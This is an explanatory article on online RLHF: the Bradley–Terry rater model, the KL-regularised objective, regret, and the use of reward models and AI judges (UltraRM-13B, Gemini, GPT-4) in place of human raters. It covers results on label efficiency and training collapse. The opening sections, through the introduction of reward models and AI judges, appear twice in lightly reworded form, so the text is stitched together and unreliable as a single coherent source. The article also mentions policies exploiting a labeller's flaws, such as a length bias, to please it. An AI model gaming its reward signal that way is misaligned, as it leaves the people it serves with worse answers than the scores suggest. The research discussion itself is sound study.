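# Reward models and AI judges in place of human raters in online RLHF

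## Online RLHF and the human oracle it assumes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to estimate what people prefer, then adjusts the model to write more responses of that kind. Developers ask for choices rather than scores because raters often struggle to give accurate absolute ratings and find it easier to say which of two responses is better, as Dong, Xiong and colleagues note in *RLHF Workflow* (2024). Developers used RLHF to train both ChatGPT and Claude.

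In offline RLHF, the developer collects the comparisons before training, and the model learns from that fixed dataset. Online RLHF keeps collecting comparisons during training, on responses the model has just written. It does this because training changes what the model writes, and comparisons of its old responses are a poor guide to its new ones. The change can be very large. Dong and colleagues cite a run from the Claude project in which the trained model's responses were, on average, more than exp(25) (about 70 billion) times as probable under the trained model as under the model it started from.

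Labs have collected human preferences in slow rounds and large batches. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong et al., 2023) describes the Claude and LLaMA-2 teams as working on a roughly weekly cycle, in which crowdworkers talk to the latest model and their new preferences are used in the next round of training. The LLaMA-2 team began with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and added about 1.4 million of its own.

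### One round

The theory simplifies this loop. It treats the language model as a *policy*, written π, which assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The model before RLHF is the *reference policy*, π_ref. One round of the algorithm that Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) analyse in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* runs as follows.

1. The algorithm draws a prompt x at random, say a request to explain to a six-year-old why the sky is blue.
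2. It samples two responses, a from the current policy and b from the reference policy.
3. A rater reads both and returns a single bit: a is better, or b is.
4. The algorithm refits its own estimate of what the rater likes, the *learner's reward model*, to all the comparisons collected so far. It picks the reward function under which those labels would have been most probable.
5. It replaces the current policy with the one that would be optimal if the new estimate were correct, and the next round begins.

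Practical versions collect many comparisons before each update, because updating a large model takes a lot of compute. They also differ in where the second response comes from. In one variant from Xiong and colleagues, it comes from a second policy, chosen to differ from the first where the reward estimate is least certain. The source of the second response has a large effect on what the algorithm learns, because the rater judges only the responses it presents.

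A problem of this shape is a *contextual dueling bandit*. In the ordinary bandit problem a gambler faces a row of slot machines ("arms") with unknown payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it. In a contextual bandit the gambler first sees some information that bears on which arm is good today. In a dueling bandit the gambler plays two arms at once and finds out only which of them did better, never what either paid. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, spell out the correspondence: the prompt is the context, the responses are the arms, and the annotator is the environment that settles each duel. (The arms here are all the texts the model could write, so the learner cannot try each one and has to generalise from a few.)

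Liu and colleagues also distinguish two settings that call for different behaviour. If the two responses go to real users of a deployed product, each bad response serves a user poorly, so the learner has to balance exploration against giving good responses. If they go to paid annotators, a bad response is acceptable as long as the learner gains information from the comparison, because only the quality of the final policy matters.

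### What the rater's answers are supposed to mean

To get from single bits to a quantity worth maximising, the theory needs an assumption about how raters choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response a to a prompt x has a true reward r*(x, a), and that the rater prefers a to b with probability

P(a beats b) = σ(r*(x, a) − r*(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

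Suppose the better explanation of the blue sky has reward 0.9 and the worse one 0.4. The difference is 0.5 and σ(0.5) is about 0.62, so out of a hundred independent judgements of this pair, about 62 should favour the better one. The model treats the other 38 as a normal part of how people choose, and the learner can use their frequency to estimate how far apart the two responses are in reward. Theorists usually confine rewards to the range from 0 to 1, which makes the assumed rater noisy, since even the best possible response beats the worst possible one only 73 per cent of the time.

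The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 5.9 and 5.4 would have given the same probabilities. Comparisons therefore can't determine the absolute level of the reward, and that level can shift from one prompt to the next without affecting the comparison data.

The theory's *human oracle* is a rater who fits this description exactly. Asked about any pair, the oracle answers at random with the Bradley–Terry probability, unaffected by earlier questions, and the same function r* determines the probabilities for every pair. Real raters tire, and they disagree with one another for reasons other than chance. Dong and colleagues grant that the Bradley–Terry model may not fully capture human preferences but defend it as a useful approximation. A looser alternative, the general preference model, drops the reward and assumes only a probability P*(x, a, b) that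 a beats b, with P*(x, a, b) + P*(x, b, a) = 1. It can represent a rater who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, which no reward function can do because rewards are numbers and numbers are ordered. Wu and colleagues prove results for both models, but the reward version is easier to reason with, and most of the questions about substitute raters already come up in it.

### The objective and the regret

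One might expect the goal to be the policy with the highest average reward. It isn't, quite. Xiong and colleagues point out that a policy which purely maximised a reward for safety would tend to decline every question. The usual objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from where it started:

J_r(π) = E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

The first term is the average reward over prompts and the responses π generates. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of the logarithm of π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) over those same responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts more probability on responses that are unlikely under π_ref. The coefficient β > 0 sets how heavily this divergence is penalized, so a smaller β allows stronger optimization of the reward.

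(Anyone who goes on to the papers should check the notation first. Xiong and colleagues write η for what is β here. Wu and colleagues put 1/η in the same place, so that a *large* η means strong optimization, and *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) uses the letter β for the inverse of this β.)

This objective has an exact solution. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, state it for any reference policy that gives every response some probability. The unique maximiser is the Gibbs policy

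π_r(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) exp(r(x, a)/β) / Z_r(x),

where Z_r(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. So the best policy takes the reference policy and reweights each response by the exponential of its reward. Let the blue-sky prompt have just the two responses from before, and let the reference policy write the better one 20 per cent of the time. With β = 1 the optimal policy writes it 29 per cent of the time. With β = 0.1, the value in Xiong and colleagues' experiments, it does so 97 per cent of the time. The same gap of half a point in reward produces a nudge in one case and a near-total switch in the other. An error of half a point would do exactly the same.

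Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt also leaves the optimal policy unchanged, since Z_r(x) absorbs it. The labels and the optimal policy thus both depend on the reward differences between responses to the same prompt, which is why comparisons are enough to learn from.

Taking logarithms and solving the formula for the reward shows that the reward of a response equals β log(π_r(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the training method in many of the published experiments, uses this to fit the policy directly to the labels, which merges steps 4 and 5 of the round into one. The learner's reward model is then implicit in the policy, and it can still be wrong.

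*Regret* measures how much the learner loses while it is learning. Write π* for the policy that is optimal under the true reward r*, and π_t for the learner's policy in round t. The regret over T rounds is

Reg(T) = Σ_t [J_{r*}(π*) − J_{r*}(π_t)], with t running from 1 to T.

Regret is the best achievable value minus the value of the learner's policy in each round, summed over the rounds. In the two-response example with β = 0.1, the optimal policy has a value of about 0.74 and the reference policy a value of 0.50. A learner that starts from the reference policy loses 0.24 in its first round, and would lose about 240 over a thousand rounds if it never improved. Theorists want to show that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, since the average loss per round then shrinks towards zero. Wu and colleagues prove that it grows only logarithmically for the algorithm above. A lemma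 in Xiong and colleagues' paper shows that the loss in each round equals β times the KL divergence of the learner's policy from the optimal policy π*, so low regret under this objective means that the learner's policy has come close to π*.

Papers define regret differently. Wu and colleagues count only the regret of the policy that produces the first response, not that of the reference policy, which produces the second. Liu and colleagues average how far the two responses fall short of the best one, and leave out the KL term. Proofs also tend to assume *realizability*, meaning that the true reward r* is among the functions the learner can fit. Without this assumption, the learner might not find the correct reward even with unlimited honest labels.

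### Models in the rater's place

Two kinds of model can replace the human rater. A *reward model* is a language model whose final layer is replaced with one that outputs a single number, a score for a response to a prompt. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which someone has already marked the better one, minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives this loss as the maximum-likelihood fit of the Bradley–Terry model, so this type of reward model has the theory's assumption about raters built in. Dong and colleagues also train a pairwise variant, which takes both responses as input and outputs the probability that the first is better, without scoring either separately.

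An *AI judge* is a general-purpose language model prompted to say which of two responses is better, often using written criteria. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) traces the practice to Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model compared responses for harmlessness using human-written principles. An early judge's verdict was whichever of the tokens "A" and "B" had the higher probability. Lambert notes that judges now more commonly write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

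## Online RLHF and the human oracle it assumes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to estimate what people prefer, then adjusts the model to produce more responses of that kind. Developers ask for choices rather than scores because, as *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong et al., 2024) notes, raters often struggle to give accurate absolute ratings and find it easier to say which of two responses they prefer. ChatGPT and Claude were both trained with RLHF.

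In offline RLHF, the developer collects comparisons once, before training, and the model learns from that fixed dataset. In online RLHF, the developer keeps collecting them during training, on responses the model has just written. These new comparisons are needed because training changes what the model writes, and comparisons of its old responses are a poor guide to its new ones. The change can be very large. Dong and colleagues cite a run from the Claude project in which the trained model's responses were, on average, more than exp(25) (about 70 billion) times as probable under the trained model as under the model it started from.

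Laboratories have run online RLHF in slow rounds with large batches. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong et al., 2023) describes the Claude and LLaMA-2 teams as working on a roughly weekly cycle, in which crowdworkers talk to the latest model and their new preferences are used in the next round of training. The LLaMA-2 team began with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and added about 1.4 million more over successive rounds.

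### One round

The theory simplifies this loop. It treats the language model as a *policy*, π, which assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The model before RLHF is the *reference policy*, π_ref. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses an algorithm in which one round runs as follows.

1. The algorithm draws a prompt x at random, say a request to explain to a six-year-old why the sky is blue.
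2. It samples two responses, a from the current policy and b from the reference policy.
3. A rater reads both and returns a single bit: a is better, or b is.
4. The algorithm refits its own estimate of what the rater likes, the *learner's reward model*, to all the comparisons collected so far. It picks the reward function under which those labels would have been most probable.
5. It replaces the current policy with the one that would be optimal if the new estimate were correct, and the next round begins.

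Practical versions collect many comparisons before each update because updating a large model takes a lot of compute. They also differ in where the second response comes from. In one variant by Xiong and colleagues, it comes from a second policy, chosen to differ from the first where the reward estimate is least certain. The source of the second response matters a good deal for what the learner finds out, because the rater judges only the responses the algorithm presents.

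A problem of this shape is a *contextual dueling bandit*. In the ordinary bandit problem a gambler faces a row of slot machines ("arms") with unknown payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it. In a contextual bandit the gambler first sees some information that bears on which arm is good today. In a dueling bandit the gambler plays two arms at once and finds out only which of them did better, never what either paid. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, spell out the correspondence: the prompt is the context, the responses are the arms, and the annotator is the environment that settles each duel. (The arms here are all the texts the model could write, so the learner cannot try each one and has to generalise from a few.)

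Liu and colleagues also distinguish two settings that call for different behaviour. When the two responses go to real users of a deployed product, each bad response makes the product worse for someone, so the learner has to balance trying new responses against serving users well. When they go to paid annotators, a bad response is acceptable as long as the learner gains information from the comparison, because only the quality of the final policy matters.

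### How the rater chooses

To get from single bits to a quantity worth maximising, the theory needs an assumption about how raters choose. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response a to a prompt x has a true reward r*(x, a), and that the rater prefers a to b with probability

P(a beats b) = σ(r*(x, a) − r*(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

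Suppose the better explanation of the blue sky has reward 0.9 and the worse one 0.4. The difference is 0.5 and σ(0.5) is about 0.62, so out of a hundred independent judgements of this pair, about 62 should favour the better one. The model treats the noise in these judgements as part of how people choose, and the learner can estimate how far apart the two responses are from how often the worse one wins. Theorists often restrict rewards to the range from 0 to 1, which makes the assumed rater quite noisy, since even the best possible response beats the worst possible one only 73 per cent of the time.

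The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 5.9 and 5.4 would have given the same probabilities. Comparisons therefore can't determine the absolute level of the reward, which can shift from one prompt to the next without affecting the data.

In the theory, the *human oracle* is a rater who chooses between two responses at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model. Earlier questions don't affect the choice, and the same reward function r* determines the probabilities for every pair. Real raters tire, and they disagree with one another for reasons other than chance. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the Bradley–Terry model may not fully capture human preferences, but defend it as a useful approximation.

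The general preference model is a looser alternative that drops the reward and assumes only a probability P*(x, a, b) that a beats b, with P*(x, a, b) + P*(x, b, a) = 1. It can represent a rater who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. No reward function can do that, because numerical rewards put the responses in order. Wu and colleagues prove results for both models, but the reward version is easier to reason with, and most of the questions about substitute raters come up in it.

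### The objective and the regret

One might expect the goal to be the policy with the highest average reward. It isn't, quite. Xiong and colleagues point out that a policy which purely maximised a reward for safety would tend to decline every question. The usual objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from where it started:

J_r(π) = E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

The first term is the average reward over prompts and the responses that π generates. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of the logarithm of π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) over those same responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π gives more probability to responses that π_ref would rarely generate. The coefficient β > 0 sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence, so a smaller β allows stronger optimization of the reward.

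(Anyone who goes on to the papers should check the notation first. Xiong and colleagues write η for this β. Wu and colleagues put 1/η in the same place, so that a *large* η means strong optimization, and *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) uses the letter β for the inverse of the β above.)

This objective has an exact solution. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, state it for any reference policy that gives every response some probability. The unique maximiser is the Gibbs policy

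π_r(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) exp(r(x, a)/β) / Z_r(x),

where Z_r(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. So the best policy takes the reference policy and reweights each response by the exponential of its reward over β. Let the blue-sky prompt have just the two responses from before, and let the reference policy write the better one 20 per cent of the time. With β = 1 the optimal policy writes it 29 per cent of the time. With β = 0.1, the value in Xiong and colleagues' experiments, it does so 97 per cent of the time. The same gap of half a point in reward produces a nudge in one case and a near-total switch in the other. An error of half a point would do exactly the same.

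Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt does not change the optimal policy either, since Z_r(x) absorbs it. The labels and the optimal policy both depend only on the reward differences between responses to the same prompt, so comparisons are enough to learn from.

Taking logarithms of the formula and solving for the reward gives β log(π_r(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this to fit the policy directly to the labels, which merges steps 4 and 5 of the round. The learner's reward model is then implicit in the policy, and it can still be wrong.

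*Regret* measures how much the learner loses while it is learning. Write π* for the policy that is optimal under the true reward r*, and π_t for the learner's policy in round t. The regret over T rounds is

Reg(T) = Σ_t [J_{r*}(π*) − J_{r*}(π_t)], with t running from 1 to T.

The formula adds up, over the rounds, how far the value of the learner's policy falls short of the best achievable value. In the two-response example with β = 0.1, the optimal policy has a value of about 0.74 and the reference policy a value of 0.50. A learner that starts from the reference policy therefore has a shortfall of about 0.24 in its first round, and if it never improved, its total would reach about 240 after a thousand rounds. Theorists want to show that the total grows more slowly than the number of rounds, because the average shortfall per round then shrinks towards zero. Wu and colleagues prove that the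 total grows logarithmically for the algorithm above. Xiong and colleagues prove that the shortfall in each round equals β times the KL divergence of the learner's policy from the optimal policy π*. With β fixed, the learner's policy therefore approaches π* as the shortfall shrinks towards zero.

Papers define regret differently. Wu and colleagues count only the regret of the policy that generates the first response, and ignore the second response, which comes from the reference policy. Liu and colleagues average how far the two responses fall short of the best one, and leave out the KL term. Proofs also tend to assume *realizability*, which means that the true reward r* is among the functions the learner can fit. Without this assumption, the learner could have unlimited labels that accurately reflect r* and still have no correct function to converge to.

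### Models in the rater's place

Two kinds of model can do the rater's job. A *reward model* is usually a language model with its final layer replaced by one that returns a single score for a response to a prompt. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which someone has marked the better one, minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives this loss as the maximum-likelihood fit of the Bradley–Terry model, so a reward model of this type inherits the theory's assumption about raters. Dong and colleagues also train a pairwise variant, which reads both responses together and returns the probability that the first is better, without scoring either separately.

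An *AI judge* is a language model prompted to say which of two responses is better, often using written criteria. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) traces the practice to Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model compared responses for harmlessness using human-written principles. Early users of such judges could check whether "A" or "B" was the more probable next token. Lambert notes that judges now more commonly write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

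An online RLHF experiment can use reward models in two roles. The learner's reward model starts with no information about the preferences and changes every round. The *proxy oracle*, which answers the comparisons, exists before the run begins and normally stays fixed. Liu and colleagues use the word "proxy" for the learner's model, while Dong and colleagues use it for the model that answers the comparisons. If the proxy oracle has a reward function r̂, an experimenter can let the response with the higher r̂ win every time, or can draw the winner at random with the Bradley–Terry probability, as *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) does. The random draw produces labels of exactly the form the theory assumes, with r̂ in place of r*.

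Cost is the obvious reason to replace human raters with models. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one preference label costs about a dollar or more from a person and less than a cent from a frontier model. At those prices, the 52,000 online labels that Xiong and colleagues budget for their experiments would cost about $52,000 or more from people and less than $520 from a model. Researchers can share an offline dataset, but they pay for labels again with every variant of an online algorithm, because each variant generates its own responses.

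Delay is the second problem with human raters. A learner that updates after each small batch would have to wait for people to label it, and the thousands of rounds that some theories call for are hard to run when each round takes a week. A fixed model also makes algorithms easier to compare, because it applies the same preferences to each of them, even a year apart, which a pool of crowdworkers cannot guarantee.

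So the papers tend to assume a human oracle in their theory and use a model in its place in practice. Dong and colleagues define a preference oracle formally and then, under the heading "Human Feedback Approximation", replace it with a model trained on open-source preference data, because most open-source groups cannot afford human raters. Xiong and colleagues prove theorems about a ground-truth reward r* and then use UltraRM-13B as a *gold reward model*, one that an experiment treats as the truth.

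Papers differ on what "online" means. Xiong and colleagues define online learning as learning in which the algorithm can query humans during training, and they class methods that label new responses with an already trained reward model as offline. *RLHF Workflow* calls its recipe online, but by that definition it is offline, since no person judges anything after the run begins. Xiong and colleagues' own experiments count as online only because UltraRM-13B stands in for the human raters.

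In the formulas, the true reward r* both generates the labels and sets the value of each policy in the regret. Replacing the human rater with a model changes r* to r̂ in the labels, but the regret can use either reward. If the regret uses r*, it is the *human regret*, the learner's shortfall by the standard of the people it is meant to serve. If it uses r̂, it is the *proxy regret*, and the problem no longer refers to people.

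## Three uses of a model in place of human raters

The value of low proxy regret depends on why the experimenter replaced human raters with a model. The model can serve as a *simulator*, where the experimenter defines its preferences as the true ones to test how fast an algorithm learns preferences of a realistic kind. It can serve as a cheap *labeller* for a developer who wants a policy that people will like, cannot pay people for all the comparisons, and hopes the model will answer much as they would. It can also serve as an *evaluator*, which scores the policy after training.

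The effect of a reward model that slightly over-rewards length depends on how the model is used. In a simulator, this bias is not an error, because it is part of the preferences the algorithm should learn. In a labeller, it is an error that training passes on to the policy. In an evaluator, it makes long-winded policies look better than they are. If the same model both labels and evaluates, the policy learns to write at length and then scores higher for doing so, and the results don't reveal the problem.

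The *oracle error* δ is the difference between the model's reward and the true one, r̂ − r*, so a policy's average score under r̂ is its average true reward plus its average δ. Suppose training raises the score from 0.5 to 0.7. The average true reward may have risen by 0.2, or it may have risen by 0.05 while the average δ rose by 0.15. Measuring only r̂ does not show which happened. This matters a great deal for a claim that users will prefer the result. For a claim that one algorithm needs a tenth of the labels another needs, r̂ is the right thing to measure, because it is what both algorithms were trained to learn.

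### UltraRM-13B as the truth

Xiong and colleagues train Open-LLaMA-3B-V2, a small model with 3 billion parameters, on prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of conversations and human preferences. The human preferences play only a small part. A first version of the model learns from the preferred responses, then writes two new responses to each prompt. UltraRM-13B labels these new pairs, of which 77,000 remain after filtering.

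Offline DPO trains on this fixed dataset. The paper's method, a hybrid of offline and online learning, starts with 25,000 of the pairs and uses the other 52,000 labels for responses that the policy generates during three rounds of training. UltraRM-13B supplies these labels too. It also scores the finished policies on 5,000 held-out prompts and selects the offline DPO checkpoint for the comparison, which makes the baseline stronger.

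Two further methods train their own reward model on the offline labels and use it to label new responses (*pseudo-labels*), instead of getting new labels from UltraRM-13B. The simpler one, RSO, tries to collect responses as if they came from the optimal policy for the learned reward. It draws candidates from the starting model and keeps each with a probability that rises exponentially with its reward. When β is 0.1 and a typical candidate's reward is one point below the best, RSO keeps fewer than one in 20,000. Xiong and colleagues propose multi-step RSO, which approaches the same target through a series of policies with decreasing β, each drawing candidates from the previous policy. In the example, eleven steps would raise the acceptance rate at each step to about 40 per cent.

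| Method | Source of labels on new responses | Gold reward, HH-RLHF prompts | Gold reward, UltraFeedback prompts | GPT-4 score against offline DPO, HH-RLHF prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | none | 0.27 | −0.21 | – |
| Offline DPO | none | 2.15 | 1.71 | – |
| RSO | its own reward model | 2.25 | 1.89 | 0.53 |
| Multi-step RSO | its own reward model | 2.59 | 2.41 | 0.57 |
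| Hybrid | UltraRM-13B | 2.67 | 2.46 | 0.65 |

(UltraFeedback is a second prompt collection, on which none of these policies trained. The GPT-4 column counts a tie as half a win.)

On the HH-RLHF prompts, fresh labels from UltraRM-13B, which plays the human rater, raise offline DPO's score by 0.52. Pseudo-labels from the reward model inside multi-step RSO raise it by 0.44, about 85 per cent as much, without further queries to UltraRM-13B. Only a simulation could provide this evidence about substitute labellers, because it defines UltraRM-13B's judgments as correct and so lets us measure the loss from replacing them, here 0.08.

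Xiong and colleagues suggest two reasons why replacing human raters with a model did little harm. A reward function may be easier to learn than a policy, so the reward model may learn more from the same labels. Human labels are also noisy, with people agreeing only about 70 per cent of the time, so an imperfect model can still provide a useful signal. They still prefer online human feedback when it is available, because learned reward models become less reliable as the policy moves away from its starting point.

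The 85 per cent figure may not apply to real people. The reward model in multi-step RSO learned from UltraRM-13B's own labels on the same prompts, which made it easier for it to match the ground truth it replaced. UltraRM-13B learned from a mixture of open datasets with labels from various sources, and it may differ from any given group of users in ways that more data of the same kind would not fix.

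The GPT-4 comparison is the only check in these runs that does not rely on UltraRM-13B. It used 100 prompts, so each score has a standard error of 0.03 to 0.04. That precision is enough to confirm that the hybrid method beats offline DPO on familiar prompts, but not to rank it confidently above multi-step RSO. GPT-4 scored the two methods 0.59 and 0.60 on the UltraFeedback prompts.

Longer responses may explain some of the gains, but not all of them. The hybrid method's responses grew from an average length of 161 in the first round to 263 in the third, and Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that this may account for part of its higher reward. But multi-step RSO's responses averaged 240 and offline DPO's averaged 241, so length can't explain RSO's advantage over offline DPO.

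In a larger run, Xiong and colleagues kept UltraRM-13B as the labeller but used GPT-4 as the evaluator. They trained Zephyr-SFT-beta, a 7-billion-parameter model, for three rounds and tested it on AlpacaEval-2, a benchmark of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compares the model's answers with GPT-4's own. The trained model won 30.49 per cent of the time, or 24.17 per cent after a correction for GPT-4's preference for long answers. Xiong and colleagues attributed this drop of about a fifth to a possible length bias in UltraRM-13B. The first set of experiments could not have revealed such a bias, because UltraRM-13B was the evaluator there. GPT-4's uncorrected verdicts would not have exposed it either, since GPT-4 also tends to favour long answers, so detecting it required both a second evaluator and a correction for length.

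*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) separates the simulator from the labeller more explicitly. It uses Claude Opus 4.5 to simulate a human expert who reads plans for alignment research experiments, writes detailed feedback and gives a score. The much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the plans and also serves as the proxy reward model. Training directly on the expert's scores provides a ceiling, and training directly on the proxy's scores provides a baseline. Each method is judged by how much of the gap it closes and how many expert judgements it uses. Measuring the ceiling with a human expert would be too expensive. Using Opus 4.5 makes it possible, but the experiment never consults real experts.

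### Ten times fewer labels

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, which a Google DeepMind team released in March 2026, one model again supplies both the labels and the scores. This simulator is a reward model that the team built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The policy is a much smaller Gemma model with nine billion parameters. Training uses up to 200,000 prompts in batches of 64, and the simulator chooses between two responses to each prompt. For the final score, the trained policy and the starting policy each answer 1,000 new prompts. The simulator computes the probability that the trained policy's answer would win on each prompt, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. The horizontal axis of the main plot gives the amount of human feedback, but all the choices it counts are simulated.

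The team compares four algorithms. The offline one collects all its labels on responses from the starting model. The periodic one retrains after every 400 batches, and the online one updates its reward model and policy after each batch. The fourth, *information-directed exploration*, works like the online one but differs in how it chooses which responses to compare. It adds an ensemble of 100 small networks to the learner's reward model, and the policy generates sixteen responses to each prompt. The simulator then labels the pair for which the networks' predictions of the winner differ most, since a label on a pair with similar predictions would teach the learner little.

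This algorithm reached the same win rate with fewer than 20,000 labels as the offline one did with 200,000. Using one model to both label and evaluate is appropriate for testing how many labels an algorithm needs. It is harder to know whether the saving would hold with human raters. The team argues that Gemini 1.5 Pro is far larger than the policy, so its choices reflect behaviour more complex than anything the policy can produce, as human choices may too.

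People could also be hard to learn from in ways that argument doesn't cover. The simulator's choices fit the learner's Bradley–Terry assumption exactly and all come from one function r̂, whereas a pool of raters contains people who want different things. With real people, an algorithm that picks the pairs it is most uncertain about might use many of its questions on pairs over which raters simply disagree. These differences might shrink the tenfold saving, but no run in the paper tests this.

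The abstract also projects a gain of 1,000 times: a million labels for the new algorithm would do the work of a billion for the offline one. This is an extrapolation. The team fitted each algorithm's win rate with the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b),

where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants fitted separately for each algorithm. Setting the two curves equal shows that the number of offline labels needed grows as a power of the number of online ones, and the power is the ratio of the two values of b. To get from a gain of 10 at 20,000 labels to a gain of 1,000 at a million, that ratio has to be a little over two. So the projection needs a difference in slope, estimated from at most 200,000 labels, to hold up to a billion on the offline side, which is 5,000 times further than the data go. The formula also sends both win rates to 1 in the end, whatever the data. If offline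 learning levelled off at some lower win rate, no number of offline labels would be enough and the gain would have no finite value. If the new algorithm levelled off first, the gain would stop growing.

### Why online training collapsed

The same paper reports that earlier online algorithms improve for a while and then get much worse, which the team calls tanking. One can return to a checkpoint from before the drop or delay the drop with a lower learning rate, but both remedies reduced performance in the team's experiments. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers (Dwaracherla et al., 2024) chose comparisons by uncertainty but trained only the reward model. The language model stayed fixed, so its policy could not collapse.

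Their own remedy is to add a small positive constant, which they call an *affirmative nudge*, to every weight in the policy update. Without the constant, the update raises or lowers a response's log-probability with a weight of p − ½, where p is the probability, according to the learner's reward model, that the response beats the other one in its pair. If p is 0.7, the better response gets a weight of +0.2, and the worse one gets −0.2 when the update takes the pair in reverse order. Adding a constant of 0.05 (a value chosen here for illustration) changes the weights to +0.25 and −0.15, so the policy moves towards the better response somewhat more than it moves away from the worse one. With the nudge, training no longer collapsed, even at the same learning rate.

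The paper shows that the nudge helps but has no experiment that would establish why. In the textbook form of such an update, adding a constant to every weight makes no difference on average if the responses are a random sample from the policy. This algorithm also trains on the best and worst of sixteen responses, which are not a random sample, so the constant can have an effect. One possible reason it helps is that pushing down bad responses moves probability to text that the policy has never tried and that is often worse.

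One explanation can be ruled out, and it is the one that comes to mind first. People who know the literature on reward models will be inclined to see a policy that exploits the flaws of its labeller, so that it goes on pleasing the labeller while people like it less. But the win rate that fell was the labeller's own. The function r̂ generated the labels and r̂ computed the win rate, and r* entered into neither. Imagine that everyone's tastes had happened to agree perfectly with the simulator's. Every label would have been the same, and so would every update and every point on the curve, including the fall. The simulator's disagreement with people therefore cannot have caused it. (Some oddity of r̂ might have made it hard to learn and so contributed to the fall, but it would have contributed just as much if people had shared the oddity.)

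So the cause must lie inside the run. The learner's reward model may have mispredicted the simulator's preferences, which could have moved the policy towards responses that the reward model overrated and the simulator did not prefer. Or the update itself may have damaged the policy. The nudge's success suggests that the update was the cause, since the update is the only thing the nudge changes directly. This isn't proof, because a policy that changes more steadily also stays closer to responses for which the learner's reward model has had labels.

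So one shouldn't expect the nudge to protect against errors in the labeller, because the failure it removes would have occurred even with a perfect labeller. With the nudge, the simulator's win rate keeps rising, but what people would think of the later policies is still unknown.

### Labels for policies that people will use

Dong and colleagues use a model as a labeller to train a good open chatbot. They trained two labellers, a pairwise model and a scoring model. The pairwise model was better at judging reasoning, with 94.7 per cent accuracy on a benchmark where the scoring model had 86.4 per cent. They chose the scoring model because it can rank several responses with one score for each, while a pairwise model has to compare many pairs, and because a length penalty is easy to subtract from a score. In each of three rounds, their 8-billion-parameter policy answers 20,000 prompts several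 times each. The reward model ranks the answers to each prompt strictly by score, with no random draw, and the best and worst become the next training pair.

On AlpacaEval-2, with the correction for length, the policy won 10.2 per cent of comparisons before RLHF, 22.5 per cent after offline DPO and 31.3 per cent after the three online rounds. Human raters had only a small role. Dong and colleagues say they could get higher benchmark scores, such as 44.84 per cent on AlpacaEval-2, but with worse results on academic tests. They chose the model they present after human evaluation on some randomly chosen prompts, for which they give no figures. They warn that scores from GPT judges depend heavily on the configuration. Their model gets 37.2 per cent instead of 31.3 under a different setting of AlpacaEval-2 that agrees better with human evaluation.

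They also repeated the training with UltraRM-13B as the labeller. The resulting policy wrote longer answers, and its win rate on the length-corrected benchmark was only 20.7 per cent. That is 10.6 points lower than with their own reward model, a larger difference than the 8.8 points between online and offline training with that model. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, the win rate fell less, from 29.1 to 24.3 per cent, though Dong and colleagues think Arena-Hard favours wordy answers.

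UltraRM-13B, which Xiong and colleagues used as the ground truth, turns out to be a rather mediocre labeller. It could still work as a simulator, because a simulator's preferences only need to be realistic enough to be worth learning, whereas a labeller's need to be right. Dong and colleagues saw a lower training loss with UltraRM-13B and suggest that its labels may have been more consistent and easier to learn. Such labels would have made the algorithm look better in a test of learning speed, but here the policy trained on them was the worse one.

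Labels from a model can improve a policy even when the labeller learned from data that was already available. Dong and colleagues conjecture that this is because a reward model usually generalises better than a policy, since judging a response is easier than writing one. They point to a labeller with only 0.4 billion parameters whose preferences helped to train a far larger chatbot to a 26.4 per cent win rate on AlpacaEval-2. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, suggest that because checking a proof or a program is often much easier than producing one, a model that kept proposing new answers and learning from the feedback might eventually exceed human ability. Their training protocol allows a human or an AI annotator, and assumes the Bradley–Terry formula for either.

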